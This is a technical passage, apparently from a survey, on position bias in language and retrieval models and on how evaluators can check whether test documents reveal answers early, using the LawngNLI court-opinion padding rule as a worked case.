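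The strength of the pull toward the start depends on how much each layer takes from attention and how much it leaves unchanged. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) compared predicted and measured influence in 30 combinations of model and dataset. They scored the error on a scale where 1 means placing all the influence at the wrong end of the input. The average error was 0.62 for attention alone and 0.60 for a half-and-half mix. Both predictions put far too much influence on the first token in deep models. The error fell to 0.09 when the predictions used each layer's measured mix, so the half-and-half figures in the table are only an illustration.

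Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and accuracy to future work. An experiment by Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, comes closer to making it. They gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 key-value pairs and asked for the value of a given key. In layers 2 to 8, they blocked the tokens of the right pair from attending to anything before the pair, as if it came first in the list. Wherever the pair was, accuracy rose and the pair received more attention in layers 15 to 20. For pairs in the middle of the list, attention almost reached the level of the first position.

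Giving the right pair the position numbers of the first pair did not have this effect, and it lowered accuracy when the pair was near the end. In this model, text therefore seems to benefit more from having nothing before it than from having a low position number. Putting even meaningless padding before a document would remove that benefit from its opening.

Layer-by-layer measurements by Rahimi and colleagues seem at first to contradict the causal account, which predicts that early text gains influence with depth. In four models, they estimated how much each position in a ten-word window contributed to the next-word prediction at each layer. The last two positions contributed 30–40% in the early layers, and by the final layer the last word contributed almost everything. The first two positions' share was highest in the early layers, where it exceeded 25% in Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo. Equal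 contributions from all positions would have given them 20%.

The two results are compatible because the causal account traces influence back to the original input words, while the layer-by-layer figures show where the information is at each stage. The model makes its prediction from the last position, so anything it has taken from the first word has to be there by the final layer. Results from ten-word windows are also weak evidence of what happens when someone puts several pages in front of a document.

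### Attention sinks

Models also place a lot of attention on the first token of the input, whatever it is, and researchers call this token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt for Llama 405B goes to it. In this case, the first token is a marker that the software puts before every text. It has no content of its own, so the figure does not mean that the model takes 80% of its information from the opening.

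Models come to favour early text because of how attention works. Each layer has many attention heads, which mix the tokens' vectors in different ways. A head's weights must add up to 1, so some tokens get weight even when none are relevant. The head passes on each token's value vector multiplied by its weight. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, a large weight on it has almost no effect. For example, if the first token has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.05, it contributes 0.04. Another token with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 1 contributes 0.2, which is five times as much with a quarter of the weight.

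Barbero and colleagues found an attention head in Gemma 7B that focuses sharply on the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it puts its weight on the start marker, which has the smallest value vector, so the head has very little effect. They argue that attention sinks like this are useful because they limit mixing between tokens. Too much mixing over many layers would make the tokens' vectors too similar to tell apart.

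The sink does not depend on a special marker. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that an ordinary first token can also become the sink, and that its value vectors are unusually small too. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that sinks appear even on random sequences. If the model uses a start marker, padding goes after it and the sink stays on the marker. Otherwise, the first padding token becomes the sink. Either way, the original opening loses at most its first token's role as the sink, so a large fall in accuracy after padding would need another explanation.

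Whether sinks contribute to primacy bias is less clear. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained the same very small model in two ways. The model put 31.6% of its attention on the first token when trained to predict every token, but only 4.9% when trained to predict just the answer to a lookup question. Both versions answered about a third of the questions correctly, so the larger sink had no visible effect on retrieval. But picking a value from the input at random would score 25%, so neither version had learned the task well enough for this to be strong evidence.

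In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) present results suggesting that attention sinks do matter for some tasks. They trained GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch to repeat lists of 64 random nouns in any order. The models tended to begin with the first nouns on the list. Disrupting the sinks removed this tendency and impaired recall of the whole list, but did not affect performance on a separate task that required recalling only the last few nouns. Sinks may therefore help a model find the start of a list, even though the first token's content barely matters. The amount of attention on the first token is still a poor measure of how much a model relies on a document's opening.

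### Training on early evidence

Many embedding models are BERT-style, meaning each token can attend to tokens on both sides. Causal attention therefore cannot explain their preference for early text, and training is the more likely cause.

Lee and colleagues suggest that truncation causes the bias. Suppose a developer trains a model on texts of 100 to 2,000 tokens and cuts each one at 512. Every text has a token at position 50, but only texts of 400 tokens or more have one at position 400, and the model never receives anything past position 512. The model is therefore trained most on the earliest positions and may come to rely on them. If so, padding should reduce the opening's influence by moving it to positions on which the model was trained less. However, Lee and colleagues did not test this by training models with and without truncation.

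Front-loaded training data is a better-supported explanation. In *Dwell in the Beginning*, Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024) followed a retriever through three stages of training. They started from T5, a Google model, and extended its input limit to 2,048 tokens.

In the first stage, the model learned to fill in missing words in web documents. It did this about equally well in all parts of a document, and its document vectors did not noticeably favour the beginning.

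The bias appeared in the second stage, contrastive pretraining, in which the model learns to give similar vectors to two excerpts from the same document and different vectors to excerpts from different documents. Coelho and colleagues compared each document's vector with those of ten equal parts of the document, and similarity tended to fall from the first part onward. The training excerpts came from random places, so their selection did not favour the opening. They suggest that the early paragraphs of web documents often represent the whole, which makes them a good guide to any other excerpt.

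In the third stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model on MS MARCO, a large collection of web search queries and relevant documents. Half of the relevant passages in its training documents begin within the first 746 characters. For 1,130 queries, the researchers then moved the relevant passage to ten different places in its document. Compared with the original document, retrieval was better when the passage came first and worse when it was anywhere else. More fine-tuning on MS MARCO increased the difference.

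Truncation alone does not seem to explain the bias. The first stage used documents from the same web collection, so if uneven training across positions were enough to cause the bias, some of it should have appeared then.

*Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* tested the effect of training data more directly. All eight of its models, some with causal attention and some without, retrieved documents best when the evidence was in the same position as in training. Before this training, the models with causal attention favoured late text and the others mildly favoured early text, so training reversed some of these preferences.

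The study measures sensitivity to position as

sensitivity = 1 − worst score ÷ best score

where the scores are for evidence in different parts of a document. On one benchmark, ModernBERT-base had a sensitivity of 0.433 after training on early evidence, meaning that its worst score was 43% below its best. After balanced training, with evidence equally often in each third of the document, the figure was 0.088, and average retrieval quality was slightly higher. Padding should therefore do much more harm to the first version than to the second, apart from any effect of the extra length.

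Training also matters for models that write answers. Wu and colleagues found a U-shape in their small networks only when the training data favoured answers in the first and last positions. In the noun experiments, Salvatore and colleagues trained models to recall only the last few items, and those models came to favour late items. Training GPT-2 on both tasks at once produced a U-shape.

The preference for the start of the list is harder to attribute to data, because the nouns were random and the models had to recall all of them. This preference seems to depend on processing text in one direction. An older kind of network that processes text from left to right also started with the first nouns, whereas T5, whose tokens can draw on the whole list, was about equally likely to start anywhere. Front-loaded data can create a preference for early text, but such data isn't always necessary in models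 that process text from left to right.

### Position or the look of an opening

A model might favour a document's opening because it comes first, or because it reads like an opening. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by shuffling the text and checking whether the model still favours whatever comes first.

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, gave Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, lists of twenty documents. For questions that the model got wrong when the answer was in the tenth document, they measured the average attention on each document. Attention was highest at the start and end of the list, and this U-shape remained when they shuffled the documents. The model's answers also resembled whichever document came first. The attention sink is unlikely to explain this bias toward the first document, because the prompts began with the question and the first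 token was not part of any document.

Relevance also had an effect. The tenth document received more attention when it contained the answer than when shuffling had put another document there. Hsieh and colleagues therefore treated attention as a sum of two parts:

attention = relevance of the document + bias of its position

Researchers estimated the bias by putting a dummy document in each position, measuring the attention it received, and subtracting that amount from the attention on the real document. The document with the answer ranked in the top three for attention in 21% of cases before the subtraction and 68% after it. The model's attention did reflect which document was relevant, but the bias was hiding this. Correcting the attention while the model wrote its answers raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, which suggests that the bias was causing some of the errors.

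Other shuffling experiments had similar results, including one on embedding models by Lee and colleagues. Rahimi and colleagues found that layer-by-layer profiles were almost identical for natural text and scrambled words, with a correlation above 0.99. At least part of the preference therefore comes from position, so models should show some of the same preference for padding placed at the start.

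Shuffling cannot rule out a learned expectation about openings, because it breaks up the text that would trigger one. A model trained on many court opinions could learn that a paragraph naming the parties and describing the lower court's decision is often followed by the outcome. It might then give that paragraph extra weight whether it appears on page one or page two.

Indirect evidence suggests that models respond to the beginning of a new text wherever it occurs. Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without marking the boundaries. Influence rose sharply at each boundary in the trained Qwen2 model but not in the untrained one. The excerpts were not necessarily the openings of their documents, so the model was probably responding to the change of subject rather than to introductory wording. A similar rise could occur where unrelated padding meets the first line of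 a court opinion. Padding copied from the same opinion would reduce the change of subject, but the first line would still read like an introduction.

If a model favours text because it comes first in the input, padding added before a document should lower accuracy on questions answered in the document's opening. Accuracy may hold if the model instead favours text that reads like an opening, because it can still find the opening and give it the same weight.

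## Checking whether the documents give the answer away early

If an evaluator puts two pages of padding before each document and accuracy doesn't change, the model may use every part of a document equally well, or the answers may all be in the document's opening, where the model still finds them. To tell which, the evaluator has to learn where the useful information is before changing any document. The evaluator can score a model on the opening alone, mark where the evidence is, or score a model that receives the document without the question.

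### Scoring the opening alone

For the first check, the evaluator keeps only the first N tokens of each document, asks the same questions and compares the score with the full-text score. Testing several values of N is better than testing one because it shows how quickly accuracy levels off as N grows.

The series should start at N = 0, with the question and the answer options but no document. *STARC* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a BERT-style model, answered nearly half the questions in a multiple-choice reading test called RACE without the passage. For 40% of the questions, the options alone were enough to guess the answer. If a model scored 50% on RACE given only the openings of the passages, the openings would have added almost nothing to its score.

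An evaluator can allow for this by calculating how much of the benefit of having the document comes from the opening:

opening's share = (score with first N tokens − score with no document) ÷ (score with full text − score with no document)

If the model scores 74% with only the opening, 45% with no document and 78% with the full text, the opening provides 29 of the 33 points that the full text adds, or 88%. Dividing 74 by 78 would give 95%, but that includes answers the model could guess without the document. When the full text adds only a few points over no document, this share is too unstable to be useful.

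The test on the truncated version also needs to be fair. Boytsov and colleagues point out that a model trained on long inputs may do worse on a short extract than one trained on short extracts, so if the test involves training a model, the baseline needs a separate training run on the extracts. With a chat model, a more likely problem is that it will reply that the extract doesn't settle the question. The prompt should therefore require a choice of label and use the same wording for the extract and the full text.

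The end of the document is worth checking too, because a test of the opening would miss a shortcut there. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) found such a shortcut in the Children's Book Test, which gives a model 20 sentences from a story and asks for a word missing from the 21st. One model scored 22.6% on missing names with all 20 sentences and 22.8% with only the last. With the last sentence alone, it did better on prepositions (37.9% against 34.1%) but worse on common nouns (24.8% against 31.6%).

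### Locating the evidence

For the second check, someone must mark the passage that settles each question, and the evaluator plots where these passages start and end, preferably both in tokens and as a share of the document's length. A passage 300 tokens in is near the start of a 4,000-token opinion but near the end of a 400-token one. The position in tokens determines whether truncation would remove the passage, while the share shows whether the deciding passages tend to come early in the documents.

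Annotators need a specific question to work from. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, asked people to summarise 100 news articles, averaging about 17 sentences each, and highlight the sentences they had used. At least three of the five annotators agreed on only 0.6 sentences per article when they chose for themselves what was important, compared with 1.4 when the summary had to answer three given questions. For an NLI dataset, asking "Which passage decides whether this hypothesis is true?" should therefore give more reliable positions than asking "Which passages matter most?"

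The plot can miss cues that affect the opening-only score. A model can use a mismatch in topic to guess "neutral", but annotators are unlikely to mark that mismatch as evidence. Annotators may also stop at the first passage that settles the question and leave a later one unmarked, which makes the documents look more front-loaded than they are.

### Leaving out the question

Some cues in a document predict the label but have nothing to do with the question. If most opinions from one court happen to have the label "contradiction", a model can do well by recognising the court's name on the first page. To check for such cues, the evaluator gives a model the document without the question or hypothesis. In NLI this is called the premise-only baseline. A score above chance means that the documents contain label information that should not be there.

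Kaushik and Lipton keep each passage with its correct answer but attach a randomly chosen question, then train and test the usual model on the result. The input keeps its normal form, but the question no longer helps. On 14 of the 20 artificial tasks in a collection called bAbI, these passage-only models got more than half the answers right. On one task, the passage-only model scored 60%, while the model with the real questions scored 39%.

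Results on more natural text varied widely. On Who-did-What, where a model picks the person missing from a news sentence, the model scored 52.2% with the passage alone and 67.0% when it also had the question. There were 3.5 candidates on average, so guessing would have scored roughly 30%. On a set of CNN articles, where the designers had replaced names with codes, the scores were 38.3% without the question and 77.8% with it. On SQuAD, where the model selects the answer from a paragraph, the F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer, were 14.8 and 79.1.

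To find out whether such a cue is in the opening, the evaluator can repeat the check with only the first page, then with everything else. Dataset designers can prevent the problem by pairing every document equally often with each label. A model without the hypothesis then gives the same answer each time a document appears, so with three labels it is right exactly a third of the time.

However, a chance-level score does not rule out cues at the start of a document. If the opening announces the court's decision, the model still needs the hypothesis to infer the label.

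### Over twenty rankers and a test with late evidence

Boytsov and colleagues' study of document search combines the first two checks with a purpose-built test. They first posted it in 2022 and published it in 2025 as *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking*. The detailed figures here are from the June 2024 version.

In the opening-only check, the query and special markers took up 35 of each truncated model's 512 tokens, which left 477 for the document. The main measure was mean reciprocal rank (MRR), where a query scores 1 if the relevant document ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on.

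The largest average gain from longer input was 5.0%, for PARADE Attention, which splits a document into chunks and learns how much weight to give each. On the main set of queries for the MS MARCO web collection, its MRR rose from 0.394 to 0.416, but it took 2.5 times as long to run. Some models did worse with more text, including Big-Bird, which lost 7.3% on average. Choosing a better short-input model helped about as much as using longer input. ELECTRA scored 0.417 on the truncated documents, and Longformer scored 0.412 on the longer ones.

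In a separate experiment with PARADE Attention, using two chunks instead of one gave an average gain of 3.2%. The gain peaked at 4.3% with four chunks and was slightly lower with five or six.

The evidence was difficult to locate because the relevance labels belonged to passages that Microsoft had collected at a different time from the full documents. An earlier attempt had matched only 32% of the passages to their documents. Boytsov and colleagues located about 85% by accepting approximate matches.

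| Part of the document | Relevant passages that start there | Relevant passages that end there |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–477 | 85.9% | 71.0% |
| Tokens 478–954 | 9.1% | 14.9% |
| Tokens 955–1,431 | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| Later | 2.5% | 8.1% |

About 15% of the passages started before the cut and ended after it, so the truncated models received only part of them. A plot of starting positions alone would not show this. The average document had about 1,400 tokens, so the first chunk was roughly a third of it. Some of the concentration of passages in the first chunk must come from documents short enough to fit mostly or entirely in one chunk, but crowd workers who marked relevant text in a related sample found a similar pattern, with 83.8% of passages starting in the first chunk.

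In MS MARCO FarRelevant, the researchers' collection with late evidence, each document begins with enough irrelevant passages to fill more than 512 tokens. The relevant passage follows, at a random place among further irrelevant ones, and the whole document is at most 1,431 tokens long. The test has 1,000 queries, each with one relevant document. If a ranker put 100 candidates in random order, its expected MRR would be

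(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.052

which matches the random baseline that Boytsov and colleagues report. The search system that supplied the candidates scored 0.207, so a ranker below that figure made the order worse.

| Model | Average gain from longer input, standard collections | MRR on FarRelevant | MRR after training on FarRelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, truncated | none | 0.016 | 0.090 |
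| MaxP | 1.9% | 0.297 | 0.328 |
| PARADE Attention | 5.0% | 0.300 | 0.337 |
| PARADE Transformer | 4.2% | 0.243 | 0.419 |
| Longformer | 3.6% | 0.233 | 0.399 |
| MosaicBERT | 2.4% | 0.120 | 0.397 |
| Neural Model 1 | 1.8% | 0.085 | 0.396 |

Truncated BERT did worse than random ordering, probably because it favoured candidates whose openings happened to suit the query, and the relevant document's opening never did. MaxP, the simpler method, still performed well without further training. It scores chunks separately, so it cannot directly favour a chunk for coming first. MosaicBERT and Neural Model 1 initially did much worse than the search system's ranking, but they outperformed MaxP after training on documents where the evidence came late.

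Each piece of this evidence, taken alone, could have another explanation. The models may have gained little from longer input because they were bad at using long text, and an untested model might have gained more. The position figures leave out the 15% of passages that could not be matched. Most queries also had only one passage labelled as relevant, so there could be useful text later in the document that nobody had labelled. FarRelevant consists of randomly assembled passages, and a model that fails on those might do better on real documents, where the surrounding text leads up to the relevant part.

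The results are much more convincing together. Training on FarRelevant showed that most of the models could use later text, which removes the main alternative explanation for their small gains. The position figures come from real documents rather than the artificial collection, and they explain why the models had so little to gain.

The published version reports the same early skew in four collections of long documents and in six collections that researchers usually treat as short-document tests. It also reports that RankGPT, which uses OpenAI and Anthropic chat models to order documents, scored at about the random level on FarRelevant. Changing the training data to remove the skew had only limited success.

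### News articles and court opinions

News articles put the most important information first, a layout journalists call the "inverted pyramid". Summarization researchers therefore use a baseline called Lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences. *Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization* (2019) notes that Lead-3 got higher ROUGE scores than many neural systems on articles from CNN, the Daily Mail and the New York Times. ROUGE counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. According to Kryściński and colleagues, even the best systems of 2019 beat Lead-3 only slightly.

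Important sentences were less concentrated at the start than that baseline suggests. When Kryściński and colleagues asked people to select the most important sentences in 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, nearly 60% of the selections were in the first third, about 25% in the second and 15% in the last. A system could therefore leave out much of what readers considered important and still compete with the best systems of its time.

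Summarizers trained on news learned to copy the opening. *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization* (2018) found that 58% of the sentences one model selected from CNN and Daily Mail articles were also in the lead summary. Shuffling the articles' sentences reduced this to 35.2% but made the summaries significantly worse. Outside news, shuffling mostly did little harm and sometimes helped slightly. *Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization* also cites a finding that adding one random sentence to the front of an article significantly lowered most models' scores, which amounts to a very short padding test.

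Court opinions vary in how early they reveal the outcome. Kryściński and colleagues state that legal documents lack the inverted pyramid, but they measured only news. The US Supreme Court publishes most of its opinions with a syllabus, a summary placed before the opinion, and appellate judges often announce the outcome in the first few paragraphs. Other opinions set out the facts and arguments at length before reaching a decision.

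Even an early statement of the outcome may not answer the dataset's question. In the Fort Thomas case, a reader who learned on page one that the parents had lost would still not know whether managing traffic counts as an "affirmative act", though some hypotheses would be easier to guess. An evaluator should therefore check whether the dataset has kept the syllabus or any editor's summary, then mark the deciding passages in a sample of opinions.

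### When the opening alone scores nearly as well

The evaluator should decide in advance how small a gap counts as "nearly as well", for instance 3 percentage points, and check that the whole margin of error around the measured gap falls within that limit. With only 100 questions, a gap that isn't statistically significant could still be large.

If the model scores clearly higher with the full text than with only the first N tokens, later text is contributing and the padding test can go ahead. If the two scores are close, padding these documents can still show whether the opening loses influence when it moves, but it will show very little about how the model uses later pages. The evaluator should first compare the two scores on just the questions whose deciding passage begins after the first N tokens. If the model does no better on those questions with the full text, it is failing to use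 the later passage or never received it.

If there are too few such questions, the evaluator can write new ones about later parts of the same documents. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) does this, partly by asking a language model to write questions about chosen regions of the text and then filtering them. This method leaves the documents unchanged, which suits court opinions.

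Moving the evidence, which separates position bias from front-loading, is another option where the text allows it. The ten places that Coelho and colleagues used for each relevant passage were evenly spaced, at

(i − 1) × (document length − passage length) ÷ 9

tokens from the start, for i from 1 to 10. In a 1,000-token page with a 100-token passage, these are 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900. If neither option is practical, the evaluator needs different documents.

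A high score on the opening alone shows that the opening is sufficient, not that a model ignores the rest when it has the full text. A judge may announce the outcome on page one and explain it again on page ten, and a model could rely on either page. A direct test is to delete the opening and keep the rest. If accuracy holds, the model can answer from the later text.

Similar totals can also come from different sets of correct answers. Out of 100 questions, a model might get 74 right from the opening and 78 from the full text, but only 66 right both times. Adding the later text would then have corrected 12 answers and made 8 wrong, so the evaluator should compare the results question by question.

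An evaluator can learn little about a model from the gap alone. Longer input improved the average scores of MaxP and Neural Model 1 on the standard collections by similar amounts, 1.9% and 1.8%. When the relevant text came later, however, MaxP scored 0.297 without any further training, and Neural Model 1 scored 0.085. An evaluator who saw only the average improvements could easily have concluded that both models ignored everything after the first page.

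## Copying later paragraphs to the front of a document

For LawngNLI, Bruno and Roth took the padding from the end of each court opinion. They tested models from 2019 to 2021, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The dataset's construction is still useful to study in detail, because other steps removed some shortcuts before they added the padding.

### From citations to labelled examples

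When American judges cite an earlier case, they often add a short summary of it in parentheses. For example, a judge citing the Fort Thomas case might add that the city did not act affirmatively to create a risk of harm. Bruno and Roth used these summaries as hypotheses and the cited opinions as premises. Legal experts had therefore written the hypotheses for real use, and each one should follow from the opinion it summarises.

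The opinions come from the Caselaw Access Project, Harvard's collection of about 12 billion words of US court decisions. According to the project's *What data do we have?*, software read the text from scanned pages and no person has reviewed it. The Fort Thomas premise has a case name spelled "DeSha-ney", with a hyphen probably left over from a line break. Scanning errors could also affect paragraph breaks, which would change the padding, because the rule copies whole paragraphs.

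Each example has a long and a short premise. The long premise is the full majority opinion, which excludes dissents and should also exclude any syllabus. The short premise is only the pages that the later judge cited. Automatic filters removed hypotheses of fewer than four words and hypotheses that shared at least half their two-word sequences with the premise. A model could have answered the overlapping hypotheses by matching words.

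At this stage, every hypothesis should follow from its premise. To produce the other two labels, the researchers randomly divided the examples into thirds:

- One third kept the label "entail".
- One third became contradictions. A program changed a word such as "some" to "none" where it could. Otherwise it added or removed "not" in the main verb phrase or, failing that, in an adjective phrase.
- One third became neutral. A program paired each hypothesis with a different opinion on a similar subject, from the same state or, for federal cases, from any federal court. It excluded any case that cited, or was cited by, the case in which the judge had written the summary.

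One neutral hypothesis is that a parade permit requirement did not violate the First Amendment. Its new premise is about a ban on parades and processions at the US Supreme Court. Both texts are about parades and free speech, so a model can't choose "neutral" just because the subjects differ.

Bruno and Roth checked the labels by having two paid workers independently label each example in a sample, and kept the examples on which the two agreed. The workers read the opinions without padding. The automatic label matched theirs in 88.8% of 140 examples with long premises and 92% of 160 with short ones. These figures may be somewhat high, because the workers disagreed on about a quarter of the examples, and the excluded examples probably included the hardest cases.

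### What twin hypotheses remove

The researchers then paired every example with a second one that has the same premise and the same hypothesis, except that a negation such as "not" is added or removed. If the opinion entails one hypothesis, it contradicts the other, and if it is neutral toward one, it is neutral toward both.

Twinning stops a model from using negation as a clue to the label. In ANLI, an earlier NLI dataset, 19.7% of contradicted hypotheses contain a negation word, compared with 7.4% of entailed ones, so a model can improve its accuracy by associating "not" with contradiction. In LawngNLI, about 58% of hypotheses contain one, whichever of the three labels they have.

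Twinning also removes some cues in the premise. A court's name can't help a model choose between "entail" and "contradict", because every opinion that entails one hypothesis contradicts its twin. But the premise can still reveal that a pair is neutral. If a model could recognise every neutral example from the opinion alone and guessed between the other two labels, its accuracy would be

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

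In practice, the best model without the hypothesis scored 45%, well below this ceiling but above the 33% expected from guessing.

The hypotheses also still contain cues to the answer. A judge wrote one twin and a program produced the other, so the less natural sentence is more likely to be false. A model may also have learned enough law to guess which twin is true. The best model scored 54.4% without any premise.

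Twinning does not stop a model from combining a cue at the start of the document with the hypothesis. An early statement that the city had created no danger would still let a model label both Fort Thomas twins correctly, so twinning alone was not enough.

### The padding rule

The rule has four steps:

1. Count the tokens in the last paragraph of the opinion.
2. If the total is below 512, add the paragraph before it, and repeat until the total is at least 512.
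3. Copy all the counted paragraphs, leaving the originals in place.
4. Put the copy before the opinion's first paragraph.

In symbols, let p₁ be the number of tokens in the last paragraph, p₂ the number in the one before it, and so on. The length of the copy is

c = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

where k is the smallest number of paragraphs that makes c at least 512. A token at position i in the original opinion moves to position i + c.

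Suppose the last four paragraphs of a 3,000-token opinion have 140, 210, 90 and 180 tokens, counting back from the end. The running totals are 140, 350, 440 and 620, so the rule copies all four paragraphs. The premise grows to 3,620 tokens, and the original opening now starts at token 621. The four paragraphs appear twice, at tokens 1–620 and 3,001–3,620.

Because the rule copies whole paragraphs, the amount of padding varies between opinions. Here it is 620 tokens, 108 more than 512. An opinion whose final paragraph has 1,500 tokens gets that much padding, which moves its opening more than twice as far. Anyone using the rule as a test should therefore record the length of each copy.

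The rule can also fail on short documents. If an opinion has three paragraphs of 200, 400 and 100 tokens, the last two total only 500, which is below the 512-token target. The rule therefore copies the first paragraph as well, and the padded premise begins with the same opening as before. In an opinion of fewer than 512 tokens, the total never reaches the target. A tester should exclude every document in which the copy includes the opening.

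Bruno and Roth do not specify the order of the copied paragraphs. Presumably they stay in their original order, which in the example means paragraphs of 180, 90, 210 and 140 tokens. But a program that works backwards through the opinion could easily reverse them by adding each paragraph to the end of the copy. The order affects which text comes first and what a model with a short input limit receives.

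### What models with different limits receive

The paper gives no reason for choosing 512 tokens, but that was the maximum input length for four of the seven models it started from. *Processing Long Legal Documents with Pre-trained Transformers* calls this limit too restrictive for legal text. It adds that even the 4,096-token limit of two newer models, Longformer and BigBird, severely truncates texts in three of the six datasets in LexGLUE, a collection of legal tests.

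The hypothesis has to fit into the limit along with the premise. A typical LawngNLI hypothesis has 22 tokens, and the markers that separate the two texts take up about four more. If the software drops the end of the premise, these are the parts of the 3,620-token example that reach each kind of model:

| Input limit | Room for the premise | Padding received | Original opinion received |
|---|---|---|---|
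| 512 tokens | 486 | first 486 of 620 tokens | none |
| 1,024 tokens | 998 | all 620 tokens | first 378 tokens |
| 4,096 tokens | 4,070 | all 620 tokens | all 3,000 tokens |

A model with a limit of 512 tokens receives only the padding, which comes from the end of the opinion, instead of the opening. A change in its score would therefore reflect different content as well as any position bias. A model with a limit of 1,024 tokens still receives the opening, but less of what follows. Only the model with a limit of 4,096 tokens receives the same opinion as before, in a later position, plus the copy. The same is true of current models, whose context windows are far longer than almost any opinion.

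The order of the copied paragraphs matters a lot for the model with the shortest limit. If they stay in their original order, the model's 486 tokens cover the first three copied paragraphs and only six tokens of the opinion's final paragraph. If the order is reversed, the model receives the whole final paragraph, where a court often states whether it upholds the decision under appeal.

The experiments used only premises of up to 4,096 tokens, which make up a little over half of the dataset. It is unclear whether Bruno and Roth applied this limit before or after padding. Their appendix describes the limit before the padding, but their diagram of the process places the final dataset split after the padding.

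The published lengths favour the first reading. A tenth of the premises in the experiments have 970 tokens or fewer, yet padding should bring any opinion of at least 512 tokens to 1,024 or more. Either a tenth of the opinions were shorter than 512 tokens, or the researchers measured length before adding the padding, which seems more likely. Another tenth have at least 3,693 tokens, and padding would take these past 4,096.

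Even then, models with a 4,096-token limit would have lost very little information. With 620 tokens of padding, an opinion of 4,096 tokens grows to 4,716, and the software would drop the last 646 to make room for the hypothesis and markers. The copy at the front already contains 620 of those, so only 26 tokens would be missing entirely.

### Selecting five paragraphs with BM25

In some runs, the model received only the five paragraphs most relevant to the hypothesis. Bruno and Roth selected them with BM25, a formula that search engines have long used to rank text by the words it shares with a query. Here the hypothesis is the query, and each paragraph gets a score. With commonly used settings, each word in the hypothesis adds

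rarity of the word × 2.5f ÷ (f + 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.75L))

where f is the number of times the word appears in the paragraph and L is the paragraph's length divided by the average length. A word that appears in few paragraphs has a high rarity value, so "speed" counts for more than "the".

In a paragraph of average length, one appearance of a word multiplies its rarity value by 1, two appearances by 1.43 and ten by 2.17, so each repetition adds less than the one before. In a paragraph twice as long as average, a single appearance multiplies the value by only 0.69, because a longer paragraph is more likely to contain any given word by chance.

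BM25 scores passages by matching words, regardless of what the passages argue. In the Fort Thomas opinion, the misleading passage about the city ignoring a warning shares "city", "speed" and "limit" with the hypothesis. The deciding passage, on whether managing traffic counts as an "affirmative act", shares little more than "street". Even if both rank in the top five, the model would still have to tell which one settles the question.

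The formula also ignores where a paragraph is, so filtering can undo much of the padding. The five selected paragraphs can include a relevant opening paragraph, so the model may receive it even if it would have received only copied text without filtering. A copy has the same words as its original, and so the same score. If one is selected, the other probably is too, unless the software removes duplicates, and the model could then receive only three different paragraphs among the five.

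Filtering also helped with unpadded opinions. In a separate experiment, Bruno and Roth searched 1,000 of them, using each of 1,322 entailed hypotheses as a query. An embedding model placed the right opinion among its top 100 results for 26.2% of queries when it received the opinions unfiltered, and for 50.5% when it received five selected paragraphs from each. Long opinions would often have exceeded the model's input limit, so part of the gain probably came from fitting later text within that limit.

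### Training on short and long premises

The main experiment tests whether a model can learn to handle long premises by training on short ones. If it can, nobody needs to build large datasets of long text. LawngNLI has the same hypotheses and court cases at both lengths, so the comparison avoids the differences in subject that two unrelated datasets would have.

Bruno and Roth made four versions of each of the seven starting models, 28 in total. One version had no earlier NLI training, and the other three had first been trained on existing NLI datasets. Bruno and Roth then trained the models on LawngNLI's short or long premises and tested them on long ones. For the 21 versions that predict one of three labels, the test had 3,966 examples. The other seven, which predict only whether a premise entails a hypothesis, were tested on a two-label version.

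BART-large reached the highest three-label accuracy after training on long premises, at 87.5%. ALBERT-xxlarge reached the highest after training on short premises, at 82.5%. Both models received five BM25-selected paragraphs during training and testing. The margins of error were slightly over one point either way, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

These are the results for six of the seven starting models, without earlier NLI training:

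| Model | Input limit | Short training, no filter | Short training, BM25 | Long training, no filter | Long training, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 512 | 74.3% | 82.5% | 78.1% | 85.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 512 | 71.8% | 80.1% | 76.6% | 84.3% |
| Custom Legal-BERT | 512 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| BART-large | 1,024 | 66.7% | 80.7% | 78.2% | 87.5% |
| BigBird-base | 4,096 | 64.8% | 77.7% | 76.3% | 82.7% |
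| Longformer-base | 4,096 | 54.1% | 70.1% | 51.0% | 79.1% |

The two best scores differ by five points, but they come from different models. With filtering, training on long premises instead of short ones raised BART-large's accuracy by 6.8 points and ALBERT's by 2.7. For every model in the table, filtering made a larger difference than the choice of training text. When the models were trained on long premises, filtering added 9.3 points for BART-large and 7.1 for ALBERT.

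Without filtering, BigBird and Longformer, the two models that could take in a whole padded opinion, did no better than ALBERT, which received almost nothing but copied paragraphs. However, both were tested in versions much smaller than BART-large, so their lower scores do not show that access to more text was useless. Longformer's score of 51.0% also seems to result from a training problem, since a version first trained on ANLI scored 69.1% in the same conditions.

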